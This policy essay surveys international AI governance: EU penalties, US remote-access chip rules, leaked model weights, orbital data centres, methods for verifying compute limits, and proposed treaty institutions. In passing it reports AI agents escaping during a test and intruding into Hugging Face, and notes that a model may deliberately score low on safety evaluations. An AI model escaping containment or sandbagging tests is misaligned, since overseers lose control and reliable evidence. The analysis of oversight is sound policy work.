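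Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of €600 million. The Commission can also order a developer to withdraw a model from the EU market. The EU thereby makes market access conditional, as the FCC does for foreign satellite operators, and the possible fines are far larger than those the FCC imposed on Swarm or DISH.

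The Act largely exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. The Hugging Face intrusion falls into this gap because OpenAI's agents escaped during a test. A developer could also train a powerful model for its own use or for its government and never sell it in Europe. The Act does not apply to models used only for military or national security purposes.

The June suspension also showed that a threat to close the market is weak if customers fear losing the product. European researchers disagreed about what to do, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*. Gitta Kutyniok of LMU Munich wanted a joint European effort modelled on the aircraft maker Airbus. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute doubted that Europe could compete with the most advanced American models. He preferred contracts guaranteeing access,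 tied to investment in data centres and backed by credible trade threats.

Röttger's plan makes better use of what Europe already has, but it would have to rely mainly on the trade threats. A contract with Anthropic would not have helped in June, because the company was obeying its own government. Europe also has less to offer as a site for data centres than he might hope. Jonas Geiping of the ELLIS Institute Tübingen pointed out that it lacks large data centres and the power stations to run them.

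### What a supplier state can do

American companies design most of the chips that train frontier models, a Taiwanese company makes most of them, and a Dutch company builds the machines that print the finest circuits. The American, Taiwanese and Dutch governments can each block supplies to a data centre they have no right to enter. The United States also claims control over what foreign owners do with the chips afterwards.

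American rules already restricted sales of advanced chips to China, but Chinese companies could rent the same chips in other countries. On 16 November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export control agency, released a rule to stop this, which took effect three days later. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre anywhere in the world that gives a restricted company access to more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). Restricted companies are those with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or one of 22 countries, including China and Russia.

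A chip's TPP is its peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100 can perform about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. The limit therefore equals roughly 750 H100s, a figure also given in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). In a year at 40 per cent of their peak speed, these chips would perform about 9 × 10^24 operations, which is just under the EU's threshold for systemic risk and less than a hundredth of the 10^27 FLOP in Forethought's draft treaty. The American limit is thus low enough to cover rentals that could not produce a frontier model in any useful time.

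The US Commerce Department can apply its export rule for advanced AI chips without sending inspectors abroad. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) reports that suppliers must ask a data centre about its customers and who owns them. If the data centre will not answer, the suppliers are presumed to know of a prohibited use. Linked data centres count as one. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) adds that chips already installed abroad can need a new authorisation if their use changes. Operators that already serve restricted companies have 90 days to get a licence or risk losing access to future chips.

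The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, except for buyers that have American headquarters and report regularly. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates, on different terms. The American government may restrict imports from countries that tolerate evasion. Earlier in November Malaysia's trade minister had said data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, so at least one host state was already tightening its own supervision.

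This is probably the strongest leverage any state has over data centres on foreign soil, but its purpose is narrow. Apart from an exemption for commercial recommender systems, the rule depends mainly on who the customer is. A Chinese company can rent 800 H100s for harmless research only from a licensed supplier, while an American company could use the same data centre to train something dangerous. Other governments have no vote on the rule. It also gives China another reason to make its own chips, and each one weakens American leverage, much as Europe's Ariane rocket did with satellites.

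### Models that nobody can recall

Even the host state can lose control of a model once its weights leave the developer's computers. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte and fits on a portable drive.

In February 2023 Meta gave approved researchers access to the weights of its LLaMA model. Within about a week somebody had posted them online. Meta, an American company with lawyers and a supportive legal system, could not get the copies back. Many developers now publish weights on purpose, which lets researchers study the models and businesses run them without depending on a foreign supplier.

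Kimi K2.7 was one of the models that reproduced the results in the Amazon report. Its Chinese developer, Moonshot AI, publishes the weights of its main models. If Anthropic's tests were right, the US government was blocking access to a capability that foreigners could still get from published weights, which the United States could not delete.

Theft is harder to measure, but the history of nuclear secrecy is discouraging. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) describes a study in which the philosopher Toby Ord found that Soviet spies had defeated the Manhattan Project's security. Ord concluded that similar security around an AI project would leave rivals close behind. Weights might be even easier to steal than a bomb design, because a thief who has them needs no uranium or factory.

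The thief still needs computers. A single large server can run one of today's big models for a small group, but running thousands of copies takes a data centre, so host and supplier states keep some influence over large-scale use. The January 2025 AI Diffusion Rule placed US export controls on the weights of the most advanced unpublished models, but the US government never enforced it, and the November rule repealed it. The June order relied on other powers, so the repeal does not necessarily prevent another suspension.

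### Data centres in orbit

Some companies want to put AI chips in orbit, outside any country's territory. Solar panels in a suitable orbit get almost constant sunlight, and data centres there have no neighbours to object to their construction. In January 2026 SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, asked the FCC for permission to launch up to a million satellites that would work as data centres.

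A filing costs little, as the paper satellites at the ITU showed, and there is still very little computing hardware in orbit. A Chinese group launched 12 computing satellites in May 2025, and Starcloud, an American start-up, launched a satellite with one H100 chip that November. Engineers would still have to get rid of the heat, protect the chips from radiation and replace them when they failed, and building on the ground may turn out to be cheaper.

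If SpaceX builds the system and the United States registers the satellites, it would have jurisdiction under Article VIII of the Outer Space Treaty and would be the obvious state to supervise them under Article VI. It could order the company to shut the satellites down from its control centre, but if the order failed, it could not seize a chip, inspect a server or cut off the power. The FCC's review would deal mainly with radio and debris, and it is far from clear which American agency, if any, would ask what the satellites were computing.

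Other operators might choose a more lenient government. Suppose a company based in a small country registers its satellites there, launches them from India and controls them from Singapore. The small country would have jurisdiction through its register, and Singapore's police could enter the control centre. India would be liable for physical damage as a launching state, but probably not for a cyberattack, because the Liability Convention was not written with software in mind.

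Other governments would have to use the leverage they already have on the ground, such as refusing to license ground stations or keeping the company out of their markets. A state that supplies the chips would have to act before launch. Orbital data centres would therefore weaken the host state's leverage most and leave other governments with roughly as much as they have today.

### Are the analogies any use?

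Critics have attacked the comparison with nuclear weapons more often than the one with space, but many of their objections apply to both. Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. The critics she cites object that AI, unlike nuclear weapons, is a general-purpose technology. They add that software is hard to detect, private companies do much of the research, experts disagree about the dangers, and nobody knows how fast AI will develop.

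These are good reasons not to copy an institution. Inspectors can weigh uranium, but they have no equivalent way to measure a model. The ITU's success would also be hard to repeat with AI, because two companies can train models in neighbouring buildings without interfering with each other.

Hatz replies that most uses of the analogy do not depend on a close likeness. She says people can use it to find concepts for thinking about rivalry, to learn what is unlikely to work, and to make ambitious plans respectable enough to discuss. The first two claims are persuasive, and a failed policy can be informative precisely because the circumstances differ. The third is weaker, because a government may discuss a plan seriously and still reject it. Her sample also includes only works that set out to learn from the analogy, so it cannot show how often the analogy misleads people.

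Some of the nuclear lessons concern relations between governments and depend little on the technology. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would have controlled all dangerous nuclear activities. Boudreaux and colleagues, whom Hatz cites, conclude that the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it saw it as an attempt to preserve American dominance. They argue that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only when each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to keep nuclear weapons from spreading.

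Soviet officials had a similar complaint about Intelsat, and China could make it about any AI agreement that preserved the current American lead in chips. The complaint would be reasonable even if the agreement also made everyone safer.

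## How could other states check what an AI developer is doing?

If the United States and China agreed to limit the size of the models their companies train, each government would want evidence that the other was keeping its word. It would want that evidence quickly, since a state that can cheat unnoticed for years has little reason to comply. Gathering such evidence is called verification, and most methods for verifying AI agreements are at an early stage.

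### What would an agreement ask them to check?

A government might want to know where another country's large chip clusters are, how much compute a training run used and what the resulting model can do. It might also ask whether the developer has safeguards and reports its accidents.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the work into four checks. If a developer declares a training run, checkers must confirm that the run produced the model and that the model has the properties the developer claims. They must also account for everything else the developer's known data centres did, and confirm that the developer has no hidden ones. Anyone trying to cheat will look for the weakest check, so checking declared training very well achieves little if nobody looks for undeclared sites.

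Most proposals start with chips. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* explains that chips are physical objects that people can count and withhold, whereas data and algorithms are easy to copy. Researchers also cannot yet interpret a model's inner workings well enough to prove anything about them to a rival government.

### How much hardware does a large training run need?

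Nvidia's H100 chips have a peak speed of about 990 trillion operations a second, but they spend much of their time waiting for data. Assuming again that they average 40 per cent of their peak speed, each chip performs about 3.4 × 10^19 operations a day. A training run of 10^26 FLOP then needs 2.92 million chip-days, so a developer could finish it in 100 days with about 29,200 chips.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) assumes that 10,000 H100s draw roughly 10 megawatts (MW), or 1,000 watts per chip. At that rate, the run would draw 29 MW and consume about 70 million kilowatt-hours, roughly what 26,000 British homes use in a year. The table applies the same assumptions to runs of other sizes.

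| Training run (FLOP) | Chips needed to finish in 100 days | Power (MW) | Time needed with 10,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 290 | 0.3 | 3 days |
| 10^25 | 2,900 | 3 | 29 days |
| 10^26 | 29,200 | 29 | 292 days |
| 10^27 | 292,000 | 292 | 8 years |

The results depend heavily on the assumptions. At 30 per cent of peak speed, the 10^26 run would need 39,000 chips instead of 29,200, and chips twice as fast would halve the number needed.

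Outsiders could see signs of the 10^26 FLOP training run, such as a large building with heavy cooling equipment and a connection to the power grid. Somebody would also have sold the developer the chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, puts the 2025 price of 16 H100s at about $500,000. At that price, the chips for the run would cost around $900 million.

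These traces would not reveal what the chips were computing, but the size of a site limits how much computing it can do. Even at full theoretical speed, 10,000 H100s would need more than three years for a run of 10^27 FLOP, so an observer who could count the chips could rule out such a run without going inside.

### Finding the data centres

Other states can use satellites to look for data centres without anyone's consent. Analysts look for cooling equipment, and a site with 10,000 chips needs large water-cooled plants or rows of cooling towers. Koopmanschap and Barten calculate that such a site could fit into 2,000 square metres, and few buildings that small have cooling towers. Smaller sites are harder to identify, because a data centre with 1,000 chips can use the same type of cooler as a hospital or hotel, and one with 100 fits into a 12-metre container.

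In one study using public satellite images, a computer program recognised every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below that level. Intelligence agencies may do better, but a 100-day training run at the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP needs only about 3 MW, so satellites could easily miss it. Aircraft take sharper pictures, but they need permission to enter a country's airspace and, like satellites, see only the outside of a building.

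Electricity records can help other states find data centres if the utility, and in practice the host government, will share them. A data centre, unlike an office, tends to draw the same power day and night. Some factories do too, as do cryptocurrency mines, of which American officials have identified 137, so steady use alone doesn't identify a data centre. Small sites are hard to find this way because millions of ordinary businesses each use at least as much electricity as a site with 100 chips.

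### Following the chips

Chip records depend mainly on the governments and companies that supply the hardware, including the three firms that make all the high-speed memory, the Taiwanese chipmaker and the Dutch machine builder. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes giving each advanced chip a unique number, entering it in a registry, recording each change of owner and auditing buyers at random. The buyer's government would have to admit the auditors.

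No such international registry exists, but outsiders can already learn a lot from public information. The research organisation Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. It matched only 15 per cent of the chips to particular buildings, though it was looking just for the largest sites.

Koopmanschap and Barten think a fuller search would leave about a million chips unaccounted for. If those chips were as fast as H100s, they could carry out 34 training runs of 10^26 operations each at the same time. A registry would do more to control future chips than to find existing ones. It would also require China to let outsiders monitor its chip factories.

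### Looking inside

Inspectors can count the chips in a data centre, compare the count with sales records and look for signs of tampering. They can also confirm that machines are switched off. Like nuclear inspectors, they need the host state's consent. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons, cannot enforce its rules by itself, and an AI agency would probably have the same problem.

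States could begin such inspections without new technology. But an inspector cannot tell what a chip is computing by looking at it, so the main research effort is on devices that record it. Baker and colleagues describe security features inside chips that could log what each chip runs. These features would reveal the most, but rival governments would first need to be convinced that the manufacturer had not built in a secret way to defeat them, and older chips might need replacing.

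Devices outside the chips would be easier to add to existing data centres. A network tap copies the data passing between chips, so checkers can compare it with the work the developer declared. A power meter gives a rougher idea of whether the chips are training a model or running one. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) instead proposes recording the traffic between a whole cluster and the outside world, which would mean monitoring one link rather than thousands of chips.

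Checkers can also test training records by repeating part of the work. The developer saves copies of the model's weights at intervals during training, and declares the data and code it used in between. A checker picks an interval at random, repeats the declared steps from the earlier copy, and sees whether the result is close enough to the later copy.

Randomly checking a small part of the record can be quite effective. Suppose the record has 1,000 intervals and the developer has falsified 50 of them. A checker who repeats 60 at random has about a 96 per cent chance of picking at least one false interval. It is harder to guarantee that the checker will recognise it as false, and Baker and colleagues list tests for deceptive data and code among the unsolved problems.

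An accurate record of one run also does not rule out a second, undeclared run on the same chips. Checkers therefore have to compare the total declared work with what the data centre could have done. If the chips in the worked example had averaged 45 per cent of their peak speed rather than 40, the extra work over 100 days would have been about 1.25 × 10^25 FLOP, more than the EU's threshold for a model with systemic risk. The power meters and estimates would have to be very accurate to detect it.

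### Testing models and protecting staff

Counting operations cannot establish whether a model is dangerous. To assess that, outside evaluators need access from the developer, and Britain's AI Security Institute already tests some models before release. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reports the institute's view that evaluations cannot yet certify a system as safe. Small changes in the wording of a question can alter a model's score, and nobody can list every dangerous ability in advance.

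A worrying test result can also be hard to interpret. Scholefield and colleagues cite the researcher Luca Righetti, who argues that a model that cannot answer difficult biology questions is probably no help in making a biological weapon, but a model that can answer them is not necessarily dangerous. He recommends tests that more closely reflect the feared harm, such as a controlled trial of how much a model helps people without training. A low score is less reassuring when the developer wants the model to be judged safe, because the model may deliberately do badly on the test.

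Evaluators can check a model's safeguards by trying to bypass them, but they also need to know that the model in daily use is the one they tested. Testing the public version will not reveal whether the developer uses a different model internally or supplies one to its government.

Reports of accidents are even harder to check. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the victim disclosed the attack. If the agents had caused trouble only inside OpenAI, no outsider could have noticed, and other governments would have had to rely on the company or its staff to report it.

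Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes the closest to ready, since they need no new technology and other industries already have them. An employee can report a hidden data centre, a false training record or an accident that managers kept quiet. The programmes need little cooperation from the company, but they need a government willing to protect people who embarrass it. Like interviews with staff, they are less reliable when only a few loyal employees know about a violation.

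### How long would the missing technology take?

Experts consulted by the UN Scientific Advisory Board gave estimates for chip-based verification that ranged from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility". In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) conclude that states could not verify rules on data-centre computing in 2025, but probably could after five years of serious effort. Their preferred system would need special monitoring hardware and a data centre that all sides had checked.

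There are now some prototypes. In the summer of 2026, *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, from the British engineering firm Amodo, described the firm's pilot system for repeating computations on a rack of Nvidia chips. Another company, Lucid Computing, was running a test site where a government-funded team tried to defeat the devices and published the failures as well as the successes. Amodo wants more funding for the field, which is a reason for some caution about its optimism, but tests by a team trying to defeat the devices are much better evidence than a design on paper.

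In August 2026 the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, judged that none of the main technical methods was mature and estimated that barely 50 people worldwide were working on them. A single advanced server can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, a full rack more than $3 million, and an ideal cluster for prototypes tens of millions. These sums are small beside the $900 million of chips in the worked example, so money is probably a smaller obstacle than the shortage of specialists and the time needed to install devices that rival governments trust.

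### Can inspectors check a model without learning its secrets?

Inspectors who can copy a model's weights can steal the model, and military leaders will not want foreigners to see how their forces use AI. The need to protect these secrets is the most serious political objection to verification, because the governments whose compliance matters most also have the most to hide.

Several designs are meant to reveal only the answer to an agreed question. In confidential computing, the developer supplies a secret model and the evaluator a secret test. A protected part of a chip runs code that both sides have reviewed and releases only the score. The UN Scientific Advisory Board notes that recent chips can already do some of this, but doubts that the protection would withstand every government's attempts to break it. The two sides could also build and guard a neutral data centre together. IFP mentions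 a more speculative idea, in which a trusted AI system would inspect the secret material, report whether there had been a breach and then erase its memory.

These are good replies to a company that fears industrial espionage, but they are less convincing to armed forces, which may not want to disclose even where their computers are. Harack and colleagues expect only limited verification of AI-enabled weapons after five years of work. An agreement could exempt military systems, but a government could then move a prohibited training run into a military data centre.

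### What if training moves to many small sites?

Developers can already divide some training among several data centres. If they could spread the 10^26 run over 30 sites, each would have about 1,000 chips and draw 1 MW, and satellites would probably not detect any of them. Harack and colleagues assume that training across many small sites will become practical with little loss of efficiency, and design their methods to cover small data centres too.

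Chip records remain useful in that case because they do not depend on the size of the building. Koopmanschap and Barten expect both chip tracking and the monitoring of known sites to keep working at lower limits, although more sites would make them more expensive. The search for hidden sites would fail first. A developer could also rent computing power from several cloud companies without telling any of them about the whole run. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* compares this to splitting a bank transfer to stay below a reporting limit. Banks counter that by identifying their customers and sharing information, and cloud companies could do the same.

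### Why do compute thresholds go out of date?

A fixed compute threshold becomes outdated for two reasons, which call for opposite changes. The largest training runs keep growing, so the threshold gradually covers more ordinary models. In 2024 Belfield described 10^26 FLOP as larger than any run yet carried out, and expected governments to raise that threshold over time. Meanwhile, better algorithms let developers reach the same ability with less compute, so a government worried about a particular danger has to lower its threshold.

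If better algorithms halved the compute needed each year, an ability that took 10^26 FLOP would take 10^25 a little over three years later. With the same chips and a 100-day run, the power needed would drop below 10 MW after about 18 months. The threshold would then have to cover sites that satellites cannot reliably find.

Nobody knows how much computation makes a training run dangerous, and proposed thresholds differ by a factor of a million. Andrea Miotti, an AI policy campaigner, co-wrote proposals at both ends of the range. The first, in 2023, suggested a threshold of 10^21 FLOP, while the second, in 2025, would ban runs above 10^27 and require licences from 10^25. Scher and colleagues would ban runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval from 10^22.

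Limits on unmonitored chips have to match these thresholds. Scher and colleagues would allow up to 16 H100s outside monitored sites. On the assumptions used above, those chips would take five years to reach 10^24 FLOP but only 18 days to reach 10^22, so the ban would be much harder to evade than the approval requirement.

The usual remedy is to revise the threshold often. Scholefield and colleagues cite proposals for reviews every year or even every couple of months. Such frequent reviews would be hard for a body that works by consensus, as COPUOS does. An agreement could let a technical committee change the threshold, but governments would then be accepting limits they had not seen when they signed.

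Scher and colleagues would also restrict research into better algorithms. This addresses the cause of the problem, but a few people with an idea are much harder to find than 29,200 chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) explores ways to check such restrictions, and acknowledges that publishing these methods could also help people evade the restrictions.

### Which rules could states check now?

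With the tools available in late 2026, the answer depends heavily on how much access the other government allows:

| Rule | Could another state check it now? |
|---|---|
| No new data centres above about 10 MW | Mostly, by satellite, unless the builder takes trouble to conceal them |
| A known data centre stays switched off | Yes, if inspectors can enter |
| A model takes an agreed safety test | Yes, if the developer gives access, but the result cannot prove the model safe |
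| A known data centre trains nothing above a threshold | Not reliably while it continues other work |
| No hidden clusters of 1,000 chips or fewer | No |
| Developers report every serious incident | No, although victims and whistleblowers may reveal some |
| Armed forces follow limits on how they use AI | Hardly at all |

A complete halt at known sites is therefore easier to check than a limit on the work done there. Many people who want verification would prefer the limit. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the American government to support tools for pacing AI development. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Fortune (2026) that the signatories he had spoken to wanted only the option of slowing down later, not a pause. IFP warns that without better technology, "pacing" could in practice mean a pause, because governments that could not tell permitted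 from forbidden work might have to stop both.

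## How would the proposed AI institutions secure compliance?

The main proposals for international AI institutions rely on member governments to control developers at home, and on trade, chip supplies or coercion to influence governments that don't join. None relies on an international police force, so if a whistleblower or a satellite reveals that a developer has broken an international rule, a government still has to stop the developer.

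The proposals also differ in how closely outsiders would monitor compliance. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) describes a range of options. Governments could report on themselves, as they do under the Paris climate agreement. An international body could check whether each country has good rules and enforces them, as happens in aviation and shipping. Or inspectors could visit large data centres.

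### Certifying countries

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization (IAIO) that would certify countries rather than companies. National regulators would license developers, and the IAIO would certify a country if its laws met an international standard and its regulator could enforce them. *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI* (Trager, Kreps and Harack) suggests that a few major countries could start the scheme. *International governance of civilian AI via jurisdictional certification* (Harack, 2024) adds that they would not need a treaty, since each could write the scheme's trade rules into its own law.

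In the version Trager and colleagues sketch, a developer needs a licence to train a model with more than about 10^24 FLOP and must tell its national regulator about the training method, data and hardware before starting. Operators of data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips also need a licence. They must account for the chips they buy, turn away unlicensed developers and report customers who train frontier models. The government shows the IAIO how it regulates. Military and intelligence systems are exempt.

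Members refuse products whose supply chains include AI from a country without a certificate, and they can also stop selling that country advanced chips. One model is the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering and publishes a "grey list" of countries with weak controls. Bulgaria promised in October 2023 to improve its controls and was still on the list in June 2026. The threat of being listed can push a government to fix its laws, but it works far too slowly to stop a 100-day training run.

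Harack distinguishes a basic version of the scheme from a strong one. In the basic version, each member decides whether to restrict trade, so each may leave the others to bear the cost of restrictions. In the strong version, a country can get a certificate only if its law includes the restrictions. A government that wanted to keep trading with an uncertified country would have to change the international rule or risk losing its own certificate.

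Requiring members to refuse AI from uncertified countries is a good way to discourage free-riding by small and medium-sized countries, but the rule would probably not survive a dispute with a very large one. If the United States lost its certificate, every member would have to give up American AI or break the rule, and many would prefer to change the rule. Trager and colleagues concede that the exit of a few key markets could set off further exits that weaken or end the agreement.

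The import ban would also be hard to apply to goods made with the help of uncertified models. Customs officers can find CFCs in a refrigerator, but they couldn't tell from inspecting a car that engineers had designed it with an uncertified model. The members of the Montreal Protocol considered banning goods made with CFCs but not containing them, and decided it was not feasible. The ban would be easier to apply to AI services sold directly from an uncertified country, and blocking those services might be most of what it achieved.

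Trager and colleagues leave the IAIO's voting rules open. They suggest reserving some board seats for the countries with the most advanced AI industries, as the IAEA does for nuclear technology, while still giving other countries a say. The IAIO could be a UN agency, an independent non-profit or a partnership between governments and private bodies.

Poorer countries might lose trade because they could not afford a regulator. To avoid this, the IAIO would monitor companies on behalf of any government that asked, and that government would only have to impose the penalties. It would also help countries build their own regulators, much as American advisers helped Mexico recover its aviation rating. This addresses the cost of joining, but not the complaint that richer countries would have written most of the standards.

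A country with leading developers would have its own regulator check them, which would keep their secrets from foreign inspectors. But other countries would have to trust that regulator, and a government that sees its AI industry as a national asset may be slow to report that one of its companies has cheated.

### Making chip supplies depend on regulation

Belfield also wants an international body to certify national rules, but would enforce them mainly by restricting chip imports. He proposes an International AI Agency modelled on the IAEA and a Secure Chips Agreement modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. A country without a certified system of regulation could not import the most advanced chips.

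The agency would grow out of the network of government AI safety institutes, which included ten countries and the EU in 2024, according to Belfield. Domestic rules would apply to training runs above 10^26 FLOP. At first companies would notify their government before a run. Later they would submit a risk assessment, and eventually they might need approval to start. Data centres would report how customers used their chips. The agency would first monitor whether governments kept to agreed safeguards, then test audits and inspections of data centres.

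The most important decision in this design is whether to certify a country, because the country's access to chips depends on certification. A government could secure compliance at home in the same way, by refusing to let a disobedient company accumulate chips.

Belfield argues that chips are easier to control than nuclear equipment. Each item that nuclear suppliers restrict has between six and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies, so a single supplier's refusal can be enough to cut off access.

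But a country that loses its supply keeps the chips it already has, so it suffers mainly because others move ahead. Belfield thought the largest training runs could grow 10,000-fold between GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, and 2030. At that rate, nearly fourfold a year, a country stuck with old chips would soon fall well behind the frontier. It could still train a model that was dangerous by the standards of the year it lost access. Cutting off supply therefore works well against a government that wants to compete, but badly against one that only needs to reach a fixed level of ability.

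The Secure Chips Agreement would also be hardest to apply to the countries with the leading developers. China is building its own chip industry. The United States gets most of its advanced chips from Taiwan, but Taiwan depends on American military support and is very unlikely to stop supplying them. Middle-sized importers would feel most of the pressure, and they could fairly compare the agreement to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which five countries kept their nuclear weapons while the others gave up the right to build them.

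In return, the mandate of Belfield's agency would include promoting research, sharing benefits and widening access to AI. Whether that satisfied poorer countries would depend on how much the rich ones shared. Belfield expects that building these institutions could take years or decades. He also says that his designs would be much less attractive if better algorithms, or training spread across many sites, reduced the need for large data centres.

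### Letting safety institutes order a pause

Scholefield and colleagues recommend a conditional treaty in which members would agree on a compute threshold and closely supervise every developer above it. Auditors would examine the model and the company's information security and risk management. An international network of AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could order a pause if it judged the risk unacceptable.

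The management audits would be modelled on those used in nuclear power. IAEA teams visit nuclear sites to read procedures and ask staff about risks, communication and resources, because staff can be careless even when a plant's equipment is good. A similar visit to an AI company might reveal pressure to rush a release, which no test of the model would show.

A pause order goes straight to the developer, so it could work much faster than taking away a country's certificate, but it is difficult to settle who would issue it. Scholefield and colleagues cite researchers who expect an institute may get deep access only to models developed in its own country, because the work requires security clearance. Other institutes would then have to recognise its results. If the American institute alone examined American models, its officials would be deciding whether to hold back their own country's industry.

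The alternative is to let foreign institutes outvote it. Few governments with a lead in AI would accept this, and the United States would probably need new legislation to make such an order binding on a company. As *Medellín v. Texas* showed, an international ruling is not automatically enforceable in American courts.

The treaty would also have to settle who bears the burden of proof. Righetti's advice on designing tests assumes that officials will have to show that a model is dangerous. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil would make the developer show that it is safe, as is normal in other high-risk industries. With today's tests, the choice could decide most cases, because officials would rarely have enough evidence to order a pause and developers might never have enough to get permission to continue.

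A possible compromise is a safety case, in which the developer sets out the hazards, its safeguards and the evidence that the remaining risk is below an agreed limit. Britain's AI Security Institute has worked with outside researchers on a template for models said to lack dangerous hacking skills. A safety case lets regulators weigh several kinds of evidence together, but someone still has to decide how much risk to accept.

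Some of the researchers in Scholefield and colleagues' review doubt that governments can agree on any treaty soon, and would rather strengthen existing bodies and voluntary standards. Matthijs Maas and José Jaime Villalobos prefer a framework convention, in which governments first accept general duties and then negotiate detailed protocols. They would list the protocols and set timetables at the start. The climate convention took the framework approach, and its first protocol with binding emission targets took effect only in 2005, 13 years after governments adopted the convention. With a similar delay, an AI convention's detailed rules would take effect after the models they were meant to regulate had gone out of use.

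### A ban led by the United States and China

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California goes much further. They want to prevent anyone from building artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at all cognitive tasks, until it can be done safely. They think a halt might have to last decades.

The United States and China would lead a coalition open to all countries and would be the first members of its Executive Council. With only two members, neither could outvote the other. Other powerful states might join later, but Scher and colleagues want to keep the council small so that it can change the rules quickly. A technical body would coordinate the restrictions and checks.

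The coalition would ban training new models with more than 10^24 FLOP and require approval from 10^22 FLOP. These limits would cover models well below today's frontier, since DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train. People could keep using existing models. Owners of more than 16 H100 chips or their equivalent would have to keep them in monitored sites, where inspectors would at first have continuous physical access. Governments would also check compliance through sales records, interviews, whistleblowers and their own intelligence services.

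The plan also depends on restricting research into better algorithms. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, an ability that takes 10^24 FLOP today would need less compute than the approval threshold in a little over four years.

Coalition members would first use controls on chips and chipmaking equipment against a country outside the coalition. If that country continued to pursue superintelligence, they could impose sanctions and eventually use other means to "disrupt, slow, or impede" the work. A version of the treaty's first article in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) would require members to help with reasonable measures against such projects, or at least not to impede them.

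Members can promise one another not to interfere, but that promise does not make an attack on a non-member lawful. The UN Charter permits force only in self-defence or with the Security Council's authorisation. The United States and China both have permanent seats on the Security Council, so their agreement would remove two likely vetoes. Russia, Britain or France could still block a resolution.

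Scher and colleagues admit that the plan would give up the American lead, which they put at around six months over the nearest Chinese company. They expect that even if the United States and China both halted, someone else would catch up in a couple of years. On those figures, the United States would sacrifice rather little. But an American government that expects AI to speed up AI research might consider a six-month lead decisive, and China would have to trust that the United States was not continuing in secret.

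Critics also worry that a system for tracking chips and researchers would help authoritarian governments. Scher and colleagues reply that without a halt, between one and ten people could end up controlling superintelligence. This is a serious answer if superintelligence is close, but it is less persuasive to anyone who doubts that, because the surveillance would begin at once and might outlast its purpose. The small council is a separate concern because two governments would control the rules for everyone else.

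The most obvious objection is that neither leading government wants such an agreement. Scher and colleagues accept this and propose starting with transparency and confidence-building measures. They believe leaders would act if they understood the danger, but leaders could take it seriously and still prefer a different response. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* observes that *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book the plan starts from, argues much less fully that an immediate treaty is needed than that the danger is real.

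### What if governments answered for AI developers?

A less ambitious approach would borrow from space law. Governments could agree to treat a developer's breach as a breach by its home state, as under Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty. Each government would have to authorise its frontier developers, supervise them continuously and pay for harm they cause abroad, but could choose how to meet these duties.

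The United States would need stronger domestic law to provide proper continuing supervision. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) lists several recent attempts. Connecticut passed a law in May 2026 for a voluntary scheme with up to five private auditors. The FRONTIER AI Act, which members of Congress introduced in July, would require the largest developers to undergo audits twice a year. Continuing supervision would require at least such mandatory audits and the power to stop a company that failed them.

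Governments would also have to decide which of them was responsible. Suppose an American company trains a model in Norway, and a Brazilian firm uses it to run an agent that destroys patient records in Kenya. If governments copied the rule on launching states, Kenya could claim full compensation from the United States, Norway or Brazil. Norway would then have good reason to ask what foreign customers were doing in its data centres.

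The claim would be harder to prove than Canada's claim over Cosmos 954, because radioactive wreckage from a known satellite is easier to trace than a software intrusion such as the one at Hugging Face. A treaty would need a register of frontier models, a duty to keep logs and a definition of damage that covered lost data and interrupted services.

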